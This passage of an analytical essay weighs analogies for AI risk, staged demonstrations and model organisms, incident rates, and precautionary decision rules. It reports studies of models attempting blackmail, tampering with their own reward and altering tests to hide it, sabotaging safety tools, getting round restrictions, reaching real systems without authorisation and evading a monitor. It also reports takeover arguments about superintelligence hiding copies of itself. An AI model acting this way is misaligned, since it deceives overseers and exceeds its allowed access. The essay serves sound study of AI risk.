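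Harms's examples show where unintended goals could come from and how developers might miss them, but not how often developers would miss one that mattered.

### Is learning within a lifetime a closer source?

Pope thinks we should look at how people acquire values as they grow up. Evolution did not shape anyone's values directly. It shaped the brain's method of learning and the innate circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and these produce values in response to a person's surroundings. Once we know all three, Pope argues, evolution has nothing to add:

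Pr(values | learning method, reward circuits, surroundings, evolution) = Pr(values | learning method, reward circuits, surroundings)

Gradient descent, like learning in a brain, changes the network that does the thinking. We can also observe billions of people growing up and run experiments on how they learn, whereas humans evolved only once. In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in his evidence about how training shapes goals, and evolution 4 per cent. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

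In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) adds that the usual story misdescribes contraception, because modern people grew up in the modern environment. The story treats them as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then put them in another, where they misbehaved. Even if a brain changes only twice a second, it changes more than a billion times in twenty years, while evolution takes a single step per generation. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs of a similar system on different data.

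Whether he is right depends on what we count as the trained system. If it is the brain, modern people are new training runs. If it is the genome, the genes that make sugar taste good evolved in one environment and now operate in another, which fits the usual story. The brain seems to be the better counterpart of a neural network, since gradient descent adjusts the network directly. Cannell similarly compares evolution to the development of technology, and learning within a lifetime to the training of an AI.

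Human learning is a more reassuring analogy than evolution. Pope expects that someone who grew up loving dogs would not rid the world of them if she became very powerful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) adds that a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to think so too. S.K., who annotated the essay, objects that people have extramarital sex even where their culture condemns it. That objection concerns behaviour rather than belief, since someone can sincerely condemn adultery and still commit it. Medieval merchants whose church condemned interest charged it anyway, hiding it in the exchange rates of their bills. With a powerful AI, we would need to predict what it does as well as what it approves of.

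Pope acknowledges that people also do not pursue reward itself. If a button gave its user the greatest possible reward but killed a member of her family, most people would not press it. Human learning is therefore a second example showing that a learning process can produce goals that differ from what it rewards. It may also show that such goals usually stay close to what a person found rewarding. But people share nearly the same reward circuits, so even billions of them are not independent tests of learning in general. Observing more people will not reveal whether an AI without those circuits learns values differently.

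### One difference, two opposite conclusions

Barnett and colleagues consider the genome the critical difference between evolution and AI training. The genome contains little information compared with a brain, and none of what a person learns in life, so selection controls motives only coarsely. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, and they expect this finer control to make an AI's behaviour follow its training much more closely.

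Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The Llama 3.1 network with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a thousand times as much. They argue that selection strongly favours simple solutions because a genome is so small. Our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and genes that made them friendly were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a network, so the network can learn to sound friendly without being friendly, just as it can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk.

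As with the cold on Mars, we can agree that two things differ without knowing whether the difference makes the outcome more or less likely. To find out, researchers would have to learn whether a network with more room for separate patterns acquires its developers' aims more faithfully or only imitates them better.

The argument also creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the more differently gradient descent works from selection, the less we can infer about AI from the outcome of human evolution. They advise against general comparisons between AI and living things, and recommend care even with narrow ones.

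### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

AI training has also been compared to raising other animals. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, has repeated a comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics above, asked in 2024 why a golden retriever would not be an equally good comparison. He grants that the chimpanzee and human evolution analogies both convey the logical possibility of misalignment, but he denies that they make it plausible and suspects that people choose them for the image they evoke.

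Barnett is right that the frightening image is no reason to prefer the chimpanzee analogy. But we can compare the causes of the two animals' behavior. A chimpanzee's keeper changes only its upbringing, not its inherited dispositions. Dog breeders changed those dispositions by choosing gentle parents over many generations. Developers alter the network itself, which resembles breeding more than keeping a pet. However, no dog has ever become cleverer than its breeders, so retrievers cannot show whether gentleness lasts in an animal that no longer depends on people. The two analogies show that both gentle and dangerous behavior are possible, but not which is more likely with AI.

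Barnett wants people to rely much less on analogies and more on detailed arguments about AI itself. He expects AIs to develop within human society, learn from human data, fill roles designed for people and improve gradually. He called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but made clear that he was describing the future he expects, not arguing for it.

A critic replied that this is also an analogy, but an undeclared one. The word "straightforward" suggests that trends naturally continue in a straight line, when they could also bend or jump. The critic argued that extrapolating without an explicit model of what drives the trend is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that an open analogy at least makes clear what the argument is.

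The critic is right about the form of the argument. Its source is today's AI, its target is later AI, and its linking generalisation is that whatever keeps today's AI helpful will continue to work. But today's AIs are a better source than chimpanzees because they share far more with later AIs, including much of the training method. The forecast still needs evidence that this method will keep working once an AI has powers that no earlier AI had.

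### Can trial and error make AI safe?

Reassuring analogies have to meet the same standard as frightening ones. Barnett and colleagues point out that engineers made cars, aeroplanes and electricity much safer by building successive versions and correcting the problems they found. They expect AI to become safer in the same way, and note that this process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

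These precedents show that trial and error can make a dangerous technology safer. To conclude that it probably will, we would also have to count the technologies for which it worked slowly or badly, such as asbestos. Users of asbestos did learn from experience, but the cancers appeared so late that a great many people had already breathed the fibres.

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI strong enough to kill everyone leaves no second attempt, so engineers must get it right while the AI is still weak. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, make a similar point about people who treat AI as an ordinary technology. They write that if superintelligent AI does threaten human survival, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

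This difference is critical if the first serious failure would also be the last. Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI will go so abruptly from harmless to unstoppable. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can observe failures and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a slow transition to raising hostile dragons, which will burn their owners once they mature, however long that takes.

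Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. An argument from similarity starts from an observation, and a fictional case cannot supply one. The same is true of the book's parables, which they also criticize. In the chapter on misalignment, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented AI company, but find almost no research on real systems. S.K. calls the metaphors an unfortunate habit that hides arguments which could stand without them. Stories can explain a claim, but the claim still needs support. Human evolution did happen, so this objection does not refute the analogy between evolution and AI training.

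### The answer that AI is different

People who fear AI often respond to reassuring precedents by saying that AI is different. Electricity and the internet did not escape human control, they say, but neither could make plans. In 2026 a critic objected that people can use this answer to dismiss any precedent, because superintelligence does not exist yet and so no past case includes it. People who fear it can suppose it clever enough to overcome any obstacle and can find a new difference whenever a comparison goes against them, so no observation could count against their fear.

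Swoboda and colleagues consider the claim that people could stop a dangerous superintelligence at several points, for instance by refusing it resources or turning it off. They reply that it would probably earn its own money, hack into what it needed and hide copies of itself. This reply rests largely on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in nearly every mental task. The definition makes such abilities more credible, but we would need observations to know whether real systems will acquire them before people can respond.

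But some appeals to difference deserve to be taken seriously. A defender of conceptual arguments replied to the critic that electricity and television's failure to automate all mental work is poor evidence that AI won't, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so. The defender names a difference and explains how it would change the outcome. The point about trial and error does the same, and it can be tested. If weaker AIs fail in ways that reliably show how stronger ones would fail, the lack of a second chance matters much less.

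Anyone who argues that AI is too different from cars for their history to reassure us also has to consider that it may be too different from apes for their history to alarm us. Rejecting a precedent also doesn't make the opposite outcome more likely, as Jaffe and colleagues pointed out about the Moon.

Pope goes further and argues that we should stop citing evolution altogether if we understand why something happened there and AI development lacks the same mechanism. In his example, a company's cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers have nothing to learn from this. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes. It would rule them out where we understand the mechanism and know that the target lacks it, and in those cases it should. But while anyone can see that a car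 has no landmines, researchers cannot yet tell in the same way whether a network has acquired goals that merely correlated with its score.

### Evidence that could supply the link

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of public debate, suggests that this is where the disagreement lies. The study used AI models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Only 19 per cent concerned present facts, although such facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. The paper describes the central dispute as design versus emergence, meaning whether an AI's makers can anticipate and control what it does or whether its abilities and failures exceed what they can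 foresee.

The table lists what each source shows to be possible and what researchers would need to learn before using it to estimate how likely the outcome is.

| Source | What it shows to be possible | What a probability would require |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Selecting for a result can produce minds with other goals | How often gradient descent does so, and whether the gap grows with ability |
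| Human upbringing | Experience can instil lasting values | Whether networks without human reward circuits learn values in a similar way |
| Chimpanzees | A gentle upbringing can fail to prevent violence | Whether training leaves some dispositions unchanged |
| Golden retrievers | Selection can produce reliable gentleness | Whether it lasts when the animal's counterpart is stronger than its trainers |
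| Cars and aeroplanes | Trial and error can make a technology safer | Whether early failures are survivable and reveal later ones |

Researchers can investigate much of this directly. They can train many networks with known rewards, vary the network size and the range of examples, and see what each network pursues in unfamiliar conditions. They can also plant an unintended goal, ask a separate team to find and remove it, and check whether the repair holds in new situations and larger networks. If failures followed a regular pattern across many methods and sizes, that pattern would be a linking generalisation supported by measurements, like Froude's law for ships, and the analogy with evolution would hardly be needed.

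The situation that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, in which an AI really could take control, is the hardest to reproduce in a test. Developers cannot safely give an AI that power, and if they only pretend to, a capable AI may not believe them.

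## What do staged demonstrations in today's AI show about later systems?

Researchers cannot study an AI that does not exist yet, so they often produce a feared behaviour in a present-day model and study it there. Some write a scenario in which misbehaving is the easiest way for the model to reach its goal. In one series of tests, 16 models from different developers worked as email-reading agents in fictional companies, where they came across plans to replace them or conflicts with the goals they had been given. The Brazilian article *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (Exame, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, made by Anthropic, attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one version of the test. The scenario left the model few alternatives, so the figure does not measure how often it would attempt blackmail in everyday use.

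Other researchers train a model until it misbehaves. They call the result a model organism, biologists' term for species such as mice and fruit flies that stand in for others in experiments. In both kinds of demonstration, the source is a model that researchers have pushed towards misbehaviour, and the target is a later AI that might misbehave without a push.

### Why a mouse can stand in for a person

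The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several accounts of what allows biologists to apply a result from one species to another. Ankeny and Leonelli think a model organism needs a scope, meaning the range of species it can represent, and a target, meaning the features it represents in them. Levy and Currie treat the animal as a specimen, and hold that background knowledge justifies the extrapolation. Biologists know that mice and people share ancestors, and often that both have kept the same mechanism. Common ancestry alone is weaker support, because the two species have lived in different environments since they separated.

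Medical researchers sometimes choose an animal only because its symptoms resemble a patient's, without knowing whether the causes are the same. Predictions from such an animal are riskier, because a drug may relieve its symptoms by acting on a cause the patient doesn't have.

The encyclopedia gives two reasons to doubt that neural networks can serve as model organisms for people or animals. The networks share no evolutionary history with them, and researchers only partly understand how the networks work. The first reason is weaker when one AI stands in for another, because a company often trains its next model on similar text and by similar methods, which is the closest thing AI has to common ancestry. The second reason still applies, because nobody knows which of today's mechanisms will persist in later models.

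Most model organisms in AI also resemble diseased mice more than healthy ones. A mouse researchers have altered to develop cancer usually gets it young, while people often get cancer when they are old and their immune systems are weak. A treatment that works in the mouse may therefore fail in people. Similarly, a model researchers have trained to deceive may work differently from one that becomes deceptive during ordinary training.

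### A model that rewrote its own reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model that learns minor cheating will go on to more serious cheating that nobody has taught it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is called the reward. Their curriculum rewarded the model for increasingly serious misbehaviour:

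1. telling users what suited their political views;
2. flattering users about their work;
3. altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete.

The researchers then put the model in a new situation where it could access a copy of the code that calculated its reward. They had not trained it to change this code. Changing it is called reward tampering, which worries researchers because a model that sets its own reward can get that reward without doing what its developers want. As a control, they put a model that had not been through the curriculum in the same situation.

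| Model | Trials | Changed its reward | Also altered a test that could have exposed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the curriculum | 32,768 | 45 | 7 |
| Control | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model tampered in about 1 trial in 730. The control never tampered in 100,000 trials, so by the rule used earlier for harmless trials, its rate is probably below 0.003 per cent. The curriculum therefore very likely made tampering more than thirty times as common. This comparison shows that tampering can happen and identifies a cause. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model to stop the earlier kinds of cheating, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

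One critic describes such studies as experimental existence proofs, which show that an AI could behave in a certain way but provide little evidence of how likely it is to do so. The description fits the figure of 1 in 730, which applies only to models that have been through this curriculum and then face this test. If one in a hundred ordinary training programmes taught cheating just as effectively, and models from the other programmes never tampered, the rate across all models in the same test would be about 1 in 73,000. Nobody knows the real share of such programmes, so the experiment does not give a rate for ordinary AI.

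The tampering was also less sinister than it sounds. The name of the file the model had to change made its purpose obvious, and the model often told the user what it had done. It is a matter of judgement whether this is a realistic small version of an AI seizing control of its training.

A later experiment came closer to ordinary training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks from the development of Claude. The model began to hide its aims and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. But the researchers had first given it information about ways to cheat on the tasks, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

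### What else changes when researchers engineer a model

Training a model to misbehave can damage it in other ways. In 2026 alignment researchers compared several public model organisms with the models they came from. Most had become much less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions, even when they still did well on a standard test of knowledge. One used its reasoning format correctly only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. Some models kept mentioning an invented AI and an invented laboratory from their training documents. The names appeared in 15.2 per cent of 18,584 responses, and in a sample of 300 such responses, 41 per cent had nothing to do with what the user asked.

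One of the makers replied that they had trained their models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably explained the first problem. Another researcher thought the damage matters for some experiments but not for others. It matters a great deal in tests of whether auditors can find a hidden behaviour, because a model that repeats its training documents unprompted makes their task too easy.

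Few earlier studies checked for such damage. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), a good model organism must show the intended behaviour reliably and keep the general abilities of the model it came from. Six earlier studies listed in the paper all measured how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

How researchers make a model organism also affects what they learn from it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues made 54 small models with seven training methods, then tried to detect the trained behaviours with four techniques for examining a model's internal workings. Success depended strongly on the training method, as well as on the behaviour, the technique and the type of model. Large differences in success remained even after the researchers allowed for how strongly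 each model showed the behaviour. The techniques were also less capable than earlier work had suggested. An auditor who succeeds with one model organism may therefore fail with another, and even more easily with a later AI whose behaviour nobody engineered.

It can even be hard to tell whether a model showed the behaviour. Anyone can see that a wine glass has broken, but researchers may disagree about whether a model deceived someone or resisted being shut down. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour need stronger evidence for such claims. One study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

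Measured rates can also depend on the scoring method. Gupta and colleagues examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more widely. Researchers usually ask another AI to judge whether the model's answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

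They also trained a model on harmless but unusual material. The judge counted 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent after training on crude bodily humour. If a model trained on harmful examples scores 6 per cent, the harmful content may have added little to the effect of unusual training. The study by Denison and colleagues is less open to this criticism, because a changed file is easier to verify than an intention to deceive, and because they had a control. But their control had no extra training, so it cannot show whether an equally unusual curriculum without cheating would have had some effect.

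Gupta and colleagues hold studies to different standards depending on what each one claims. A claim that a model wrote something false needs less evidence than a claim about what inside the model caused it to.

### What demonstrations are good for

A staged demonstration can disprove a claim that something is impossible, just as a sparrow disproves the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly. It disproves the claim that a language model would never go from flattery to changing its own reward without being taught to. That claim allowed no exceptions, so it is false despite the low rate and the artificial curriculum. Those details are relevant to the weaker claim that ordinary training will hardly ever have this result.

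Once a staged case has shown an agent altering records or hiding a change to a program, researchers and developers can also measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Anthropic defends its 2026 case studies as concrete "anchor points" for threats that would otherwise be abstract. In one of these scenarios, according to Exame, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. The researchers warned against ranking models by such results, because they ran each model only 20 times and selected the scenarios to find failures.

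The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau notes doubts about what such scenarios can prove, and the lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Both points can be right, since a company should know that its model can overrule an executive even if the situation will rarely arise.

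Engineered models are particularly useful for testing remedies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that natural misalignment is hard to study because researchers often don't know whether a model is misaligned, and many other things vary at the same time. The researchers therefore created their own cases of misalignment to test whether a supposed remedy, training a model to be more consistent, suppresses misalignment or amplifies it. In one case, every training example showed a user giving a correct answer and the model confirming it. The researchers could then count how often the model also confirmed wrong answers, before and after consistency training.

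*Artificial Organisations* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, also argues that model systems are useful because researchers can control causes in them, not because they resemble natural conditions. Biologists studied nerve signals in squid for a similar reason. The squid has a nerve fibre large enough to experiment on easily, whether or not the rest of the animal resembles a person.

A remedy that works on an engineered model may not work elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test. It acknowledged that the models might already have had information about the widely publicized test, and that good results there did not guarantee safety in other situations.

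### Counting behaviour that nobody staged

To learn how often something happens, researchers need cases that nobody staged and a count of the uses in which it could have happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw in a server, submitted a form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data, and got round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. These cases are better evidence than the blackmail test of how models behave in ordinary work, because nobody had designed the situations to make a model misbehave.

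But these cases do not show how often Claude works around restrictions. Anthropic presents them as examples, and the detailed account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives no total number of runs. It adds that many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and that Anthropic's report does not measure how often agents elsewhere act this way. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which also catches rare behaviour. To calculate a rate, we would need to know the total number of runs and how many of them involved a restriction that Claude could have worked around.

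More serious incidents earlier in the year do have denominators. They occurred in cybersecurity exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July Anthropic began checking whether its models had reached the real internet during such exercises, and found three incidents. In September it reported a fourth, after discovering that its first search had missed some transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did). In all four, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems.

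In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

| Runs with unauthorised actions | What the total includes | Rate |
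|---|---|---|
| 9 of 43 | The institute's runs with one model | 1 in 5 |
| 6 of about 141,000 | Anthropic's first search, of cyber exercises where it thought internet access was possible | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 of 9.2 million | Transcripts that a wider search flagged for signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 of 481 million | All transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |

The rates differ so much mainly because the totals include different things. The 481 million transcripts cover many kinds of work besides cyber exercises, so including them lowers the rate without making any particular exercise safer. This is the reference class problem again, and the right class depends on what we want to predict. For another run of the institute's test with the same model, 9 of 43 is the best guide, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per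 cent. That figure would be a poor guide to everyday use, where the model is not trying to break into a network and has safeguards that the testers had switched off.

Routine monitoring is closer to everyday use than staged demonstrations are. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. A rate just under 0.01 per cent could mean nearly 100 cases in a million responses. The figures also exclude anything the monitoring missed. In September, Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

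Even a perfect count would apply only to the models it covered. Anthropic built a simulated version of that incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in reality. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the original incidents, and the company calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

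A rate can therefore change sharply from one model to the next. To forecast how later systems will behave, researchers would need to know what caused the change and whether the same causes will still operate in more capable models.

### From misbehaviour to extinction

Some people cite misbehaviour in present models as evidence that AI could end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two claims. They write that research can establish particular ways for AI to fail, but that this does not by itself establish a probability of extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. One path to such an outcome has several steps:

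1. AI creates a hazard.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve or recover what they need for a viable future.

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that each transition needs its own evidence. For example, a financial collapse or a regional war would not kill everyone, because people live in many places and under different conditions. They also stress that there are other paths, such as people gradually handing over authority to AI until they could not take it back, without any sudden disaster.

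The probability of completing the path is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives the first step a probability of 0.5 and the remaining steps a combined probability of 0.001, for a total of 0.0005. A demonstration that made her certain of the first step would raise the total to 0.001. If she had already given that step 0.9, the total would rise only from 0.0009 to 0.001. Further demonstrations of the same misbehaviour could then hardly change her estimate, unless she also learned something from them about whether people could stop the harm or recover from it.

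## What precautions can a possibility justify?

Regulators often have to decide about a new technology before anyone can say how likely it is to do harm. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares their position to that of an explorer entering an unexplored jungle. She knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes, but she can only guess how likely they are to attack her, and there may be other dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks risk analysts too often act as if they were playing roulette in a casino, where they could calculate the probability of every outcome. He calls this habit the tuxedo syndrome.

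People who cannot estimate a probability tend to argue from what could happen. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), Hansson gives the name "mere possibility argument" to any argument that goes straight from a possible effect of an action to a conclusion about whether to take it. It has two forms:

- **Negative:** A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so we should not do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B, and B should happen, so we should do A.

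A critic uses the negative form when she argues that nanotechnology should be stopped because it could produce devices for controlling people's minds, and an enthusiast uses the positive form when he argues that it should be developed because it could produce devices that clear blocked arteries.

A mere possibility can sometimes justify a precaution. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. Hansson stipulates that there is no reason to believe it is, but the visitor should still heed the warning, since he gives up only a moment's fun by putting the pistol down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. This argument is much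 less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and patients could miss out on that benefit if the research stopped.

The warning about the pistol also rests on more than a bare possibility. Everyone knows what a loaded pistol does to someone who fires it at his own head, and people have often been wrong about whether a gun was loaded.

The trouble with mere possibility arguments is that anyone can make one against almost any action. Hansson points out that nearly everything we do could start a social conflict that ends in war. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it.

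### Two tests

People may consider only the possibilities someone has happened to mention, or pick the ones that support what they already believe. To prevent both mistakes, Hansson proposes two tests that make people look for other possibilities.

In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and matters at least as much. Hansson applies it to the argument that nanotechnology could lead to insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack people. Armies could also use such robots to gather intelligence. If countries are less likely to go to war when they are well informed about one another, the robots might prevent wars, and the original argument fails unless its proponent can add something. She might reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and her opponent could answer that spying robots would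 make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but each reply makes the two sides say more about how people would use the robots. Even if the opposite effects balance exactly, the test only defeats the argument against the robots and doesn't show that anyone should build them.

In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the harm would be just as plausible if we did not take the action. Armies and terrorists could attack people with larger drones instead of insect-sized robots, so to pass the test, someone who fears such robots would have to explain what the smaller size adds, for example that they could enter a building unnoticed. Hansson applies this test to the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't. Any useful technology could create such a divide, including any that governments funded instead of nanotechnology,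 so the fear is no special reason to oppose nanotechnology.

Both tests depend on whether one possibility is as plausible as another, and an analogy can favor one of two possibilities that would otherwise be equally plausible. For example, the food dye's resemblance to drugs that damage the inner ear makes it more plausible that the dye harms hearing than that it improves it.

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a procedure with five steps:

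1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists examine them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They are more serious if they involve something new, if their effects have no limit in space or time, or if they interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision after each way things might turn out, and choose a course that would be defensible in every case.

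Hansson illustrates the fourth step with a genetically altered earthworm that would aerate the soil better and eventually replace the common one. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release the worm, even if biologists had answered every specific worry, because it might have effects that nobody has thought of. This is not a reason to refuse a new bridge, because engineers have built many and the effects of a new one are mostly local.

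A false alarm from 1969 shows why the second step is necessary. Some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, "polywater", and a letter in *Nature* warned that it might spread at the expense of ordinary water until no life was left on Earth. The danger met all the criteria in the fourth step, because polywater would have been new, its effects would have had no limit, and it would have disrupted every ecosystem. But those criteria only help us judge how bad a harm could be if it is real, not whether it is real, and scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson notes that if they had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments, and we might still not know this.

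### How likely does a harm have to be?

We can sometimes decide whether a precaution is worthwhile without estimating how likely the harm is. Suppose the harm has a probability p and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is pL. If a precaution removes a fraction r of that probability, it saves rpL on average. It is worth its cost C if rpL is greater than C, that is, if

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 10 trillion dollars and a precaution would halve its probability. The table shows how likely the harm has to be for precautions of different costs to be worth the money.

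| Cost of the precaution | Pays if the harm is more likely than |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 50 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 5 |

An assessor who argues from an analogy may be unable to say whether the probability of a disaster is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, but she may still be able to choose a precaution. Suppose the disaster would cause 10 trillion dollars of damage, and that a monitoring programme costing 1 billion dollars and a ban costing 1 trillion would each halve the risk. Monitoring is worth its cost if the probability is above 1 in 5,000, while the ban is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1 in 5. Her whole range lies between those thresholds, so the same analogy can justify research or monitoring without justifying a ban.

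If she knows only that nothing rules the harm out, the rule doesn't help her, because her range of probabilities has no lower limit. But someone who rejects a precaution costing 10 million dollars implies that the probability of the harm is below 1 in 500,000. Physicists could defend a figure that low for a collider because they had counted enormous numbers of harmless collisions. When an analogy has shown that a harm is a serious possibility, few people have comparable evidence that it is so unlikely.

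A precaution can also be worthwhile even if the analogy behind it is probably bad. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) gives an example adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman. A fire insurance policy costs $200 a year, and the customer would value the compensation at $500,000, so the policy is worth buying if the yearly chance of a fire is above 1 in 2,500. One adviser puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000. The customer thinks it 60 per cent likely that the first is right and 40 per cent likely that the second is. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,200, so she should buy the policy, although she would not if she followed only the adviser she finds more credible. Similarly, a regulator who thinks a new fibre probably does not behave like asbestos may still have good reason to require workers to wear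 masks.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule undervalues research, because a study doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Suppose the probability of the 10-trillion-dollar loss is 1 in 20. A ban that costs 1 trillion and halves the risk would save only 250 billion on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a study could establish, before any damage is done, whether the loss would occur without a ban. If it would, which has a 1 in 20 chance, the ban would save 5 trillion on average and cost 1 trillion. The study is therefore worth up to 4 trillion divided by 20, or 200 billion dollars. Real studies are less conclusive and so worth less, but they can still be worth far more than they cost.

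Irreversible harms strengthen the case for waiting. A government can lift a ban when it learns that the danger was imaginary, but it can't remove an earthworm species that has spread across a continent. Delay can also do irreversible harm if people die of a disease that the banned technology would have cured, so C has to include the lost benefits and any new dangers that the precaution creates.

Hansson also objects to judging risks only by their expected losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both amount to one expected death, but many people think that preventing the larger disaster matters more. It also matters who bears the risk and who benefits. A factory owner who endangers himself to make a fortune is different from one who endangers his neighbours, even if the expected losses and gains are the same.

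*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* adds that, in the ethics of brain research, attention to speculative scenarios has taken up much of the effort that could have gone into problems affecting patients now.

### Precaution without a single probability

Some philosophers think we can choose precautions without estimating probabilities. One simple rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it would stop people from crossing the road to buy food, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed using it only when we lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what we could gain beyond the cautious option's worst outcome, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing another option. He took these conditions from John Rawls and added that the threats must be realistic.

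The food dye would meet these conditions if deafness were a realistic threat and other dyes were available, since a slightly brighter sweet is not worth much. A drug that is the only treatment for a fatal disease would not meet them, because patients care a great deal about what they could gain from it.

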